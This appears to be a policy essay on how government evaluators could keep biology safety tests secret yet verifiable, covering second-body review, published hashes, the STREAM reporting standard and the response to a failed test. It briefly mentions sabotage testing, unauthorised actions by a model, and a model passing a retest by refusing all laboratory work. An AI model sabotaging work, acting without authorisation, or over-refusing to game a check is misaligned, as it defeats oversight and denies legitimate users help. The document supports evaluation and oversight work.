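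Even security, which is simpler to check, has no common standard. Hurel and colleagues found in May 2026 that no international framework existed for giving outside evaluators access to leading models, and that companies decided case by case. They propose requiring every evaluator to pass a security assessment before it gets access. An owner would then know whether the evaluator could protect the model's weights, but not whether the evaluator's biology was right.

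A second cleared body could check the biology. Its experts would read the questions, mark a sample of replies without seeing the agency's marks, and report how often the two sets of marks agreed. They might not need to read every question. If 20 of the 200 questions were faulty, a reviewer who picked 20 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. Checking a sample also exposes fewer questions to the second body, though it would probably miss the fault if only one question were faulty.

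Some of this already happens. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute worked together on the 2025 tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, but joint testing isn't independent review. Anthropic also ran its own tests on the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 that the UK institute examined, and said the institute's findings about sabotage matched its own impression. Two organisations can compare conclusions this way without sharing their questions. Anthropic can't do this for nuclear weapons, because it runs no tests of its own in that area.

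The agency can also prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before testing begins, it puts the questions, reference answers, scoring rules and pass mark in a file, adds a long random number so that outsiders can't confirm guesses about the contents, and publishes the file's hash. If the agency later drops a question or lowers the pass mark, a cleared reviewer will see that the file no longer matches the published hash. With a separate hash for each question, the agency could show a reviewer one question and prove that it was part of the test while keeping the other 199 hidden.

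A hash doesn't show that the questions are good. A dishonest agency could also publish hashes of five tests and report only the one that gave the result it wanted, so it should have to account for every hash it publishes. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* links results to a hash of the test, but government institutes don't yet seem to routinely publish hashes of secret tests.

Reporting standards are further along. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before writing STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. They also cite Volkswagen, but as a reason for companies to disclose more about their safety tests. This is compatible with Bucknall and colleagues' use of the case, because an evaluator can hide its questions from a company while still telling the public how the test worked.

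STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Among other things, a report should give the number of questions, explain how experts prepared and checked the marking scheme, and identify the version of the model and any active safeguards. It should also compare the model with human experts or explain why it doesn't, and state what evidence would overturn its conclusions. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

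The standard lets a company leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Anthropic already has a channel for this. According to its system card, CAISI and the AI Security Institute will receive a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. An agency with a secret test could likewise give the details to a second cleared body and include that body's statement in its report.

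STREAM covers only how well a report describes a test, so a poor test can get full marks if the report describes it honestly. It also doesn't fully cover red-teaming or trials with human participants. Reed and colleagues compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the standard, but the reports predate it, so the comparison can't show whether companies now follow it. ISED also refers evaluators to a reporting template from CAISI.

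### If the agency finds a serious failure

Suppose the agency now puts the 20 questions about [procedure A] to the version the owner plans to release, with its safeguards on. The model answers 12 of them correctly instead of refusing. The owner has two problems: its model contains too much information about [procedure A], and its safeguards don't reliably detect questions about it.

The agency should first warn a contact the owner has named in advance. It can identify the exact model version and say that this release version failed a biology test badly enough to justify a delay. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators outside government to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and a government agency could accept a similar deadline. The owner can pause the release based on this warning but can't yet repair anything.

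Meanwhile, the agency sends the 20 questions, the replies and its marks to a second cleared body. A delay could cost the owner a lot of money, so independent reviewers should confirm that the 12 replies are correct and dangerous. They can then sign a short statement that the owner is allowed to read.

Next, the agency writes a redacted description for the owner's safety team. It might report that the model gives expert advice when a laboratory procedure goes wrong, and that the safeguards tend to miss questions about troubleshooting. The owner's engineers can then write their own questions about [organism H], retrain the classifier and look for the same weakness in related subjects. They can also restrict this kind of advice to approved laboratories. To remove the knowledge from the model, they will probably need more detail about what it covers.

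If the team can't reproduce the failure, the agency shows three of the 12 questions to cleared employees and holds back the other nine for the retest. After the fix, the owner should also check that the model still answers ordinary biologists, because a model that refused to discuss any laboratory work could pass the retest. The owner can use its own harmless questions for this check.

The agency has audiences besides the owner. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. The agency might give allied institutes the redacted description so they can look for the same failure in other companies' models. After the fix, it could tell the public that it had found a serious biological risk, how many questions it had asked, how uncertain the result was and who had reviewed it. It would keep the topic and the method secret.

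A voluntary arrangement lets the owner ignore the warning or refuse the next test. In September 2026 Ticong reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The refusal came only weeks after the institute had reported the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5. The account doesn't show that the report caused the refusal, and access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to selected American organisations at the time. But an institute without early access can't report a failure in time for the owner to fix it before release.
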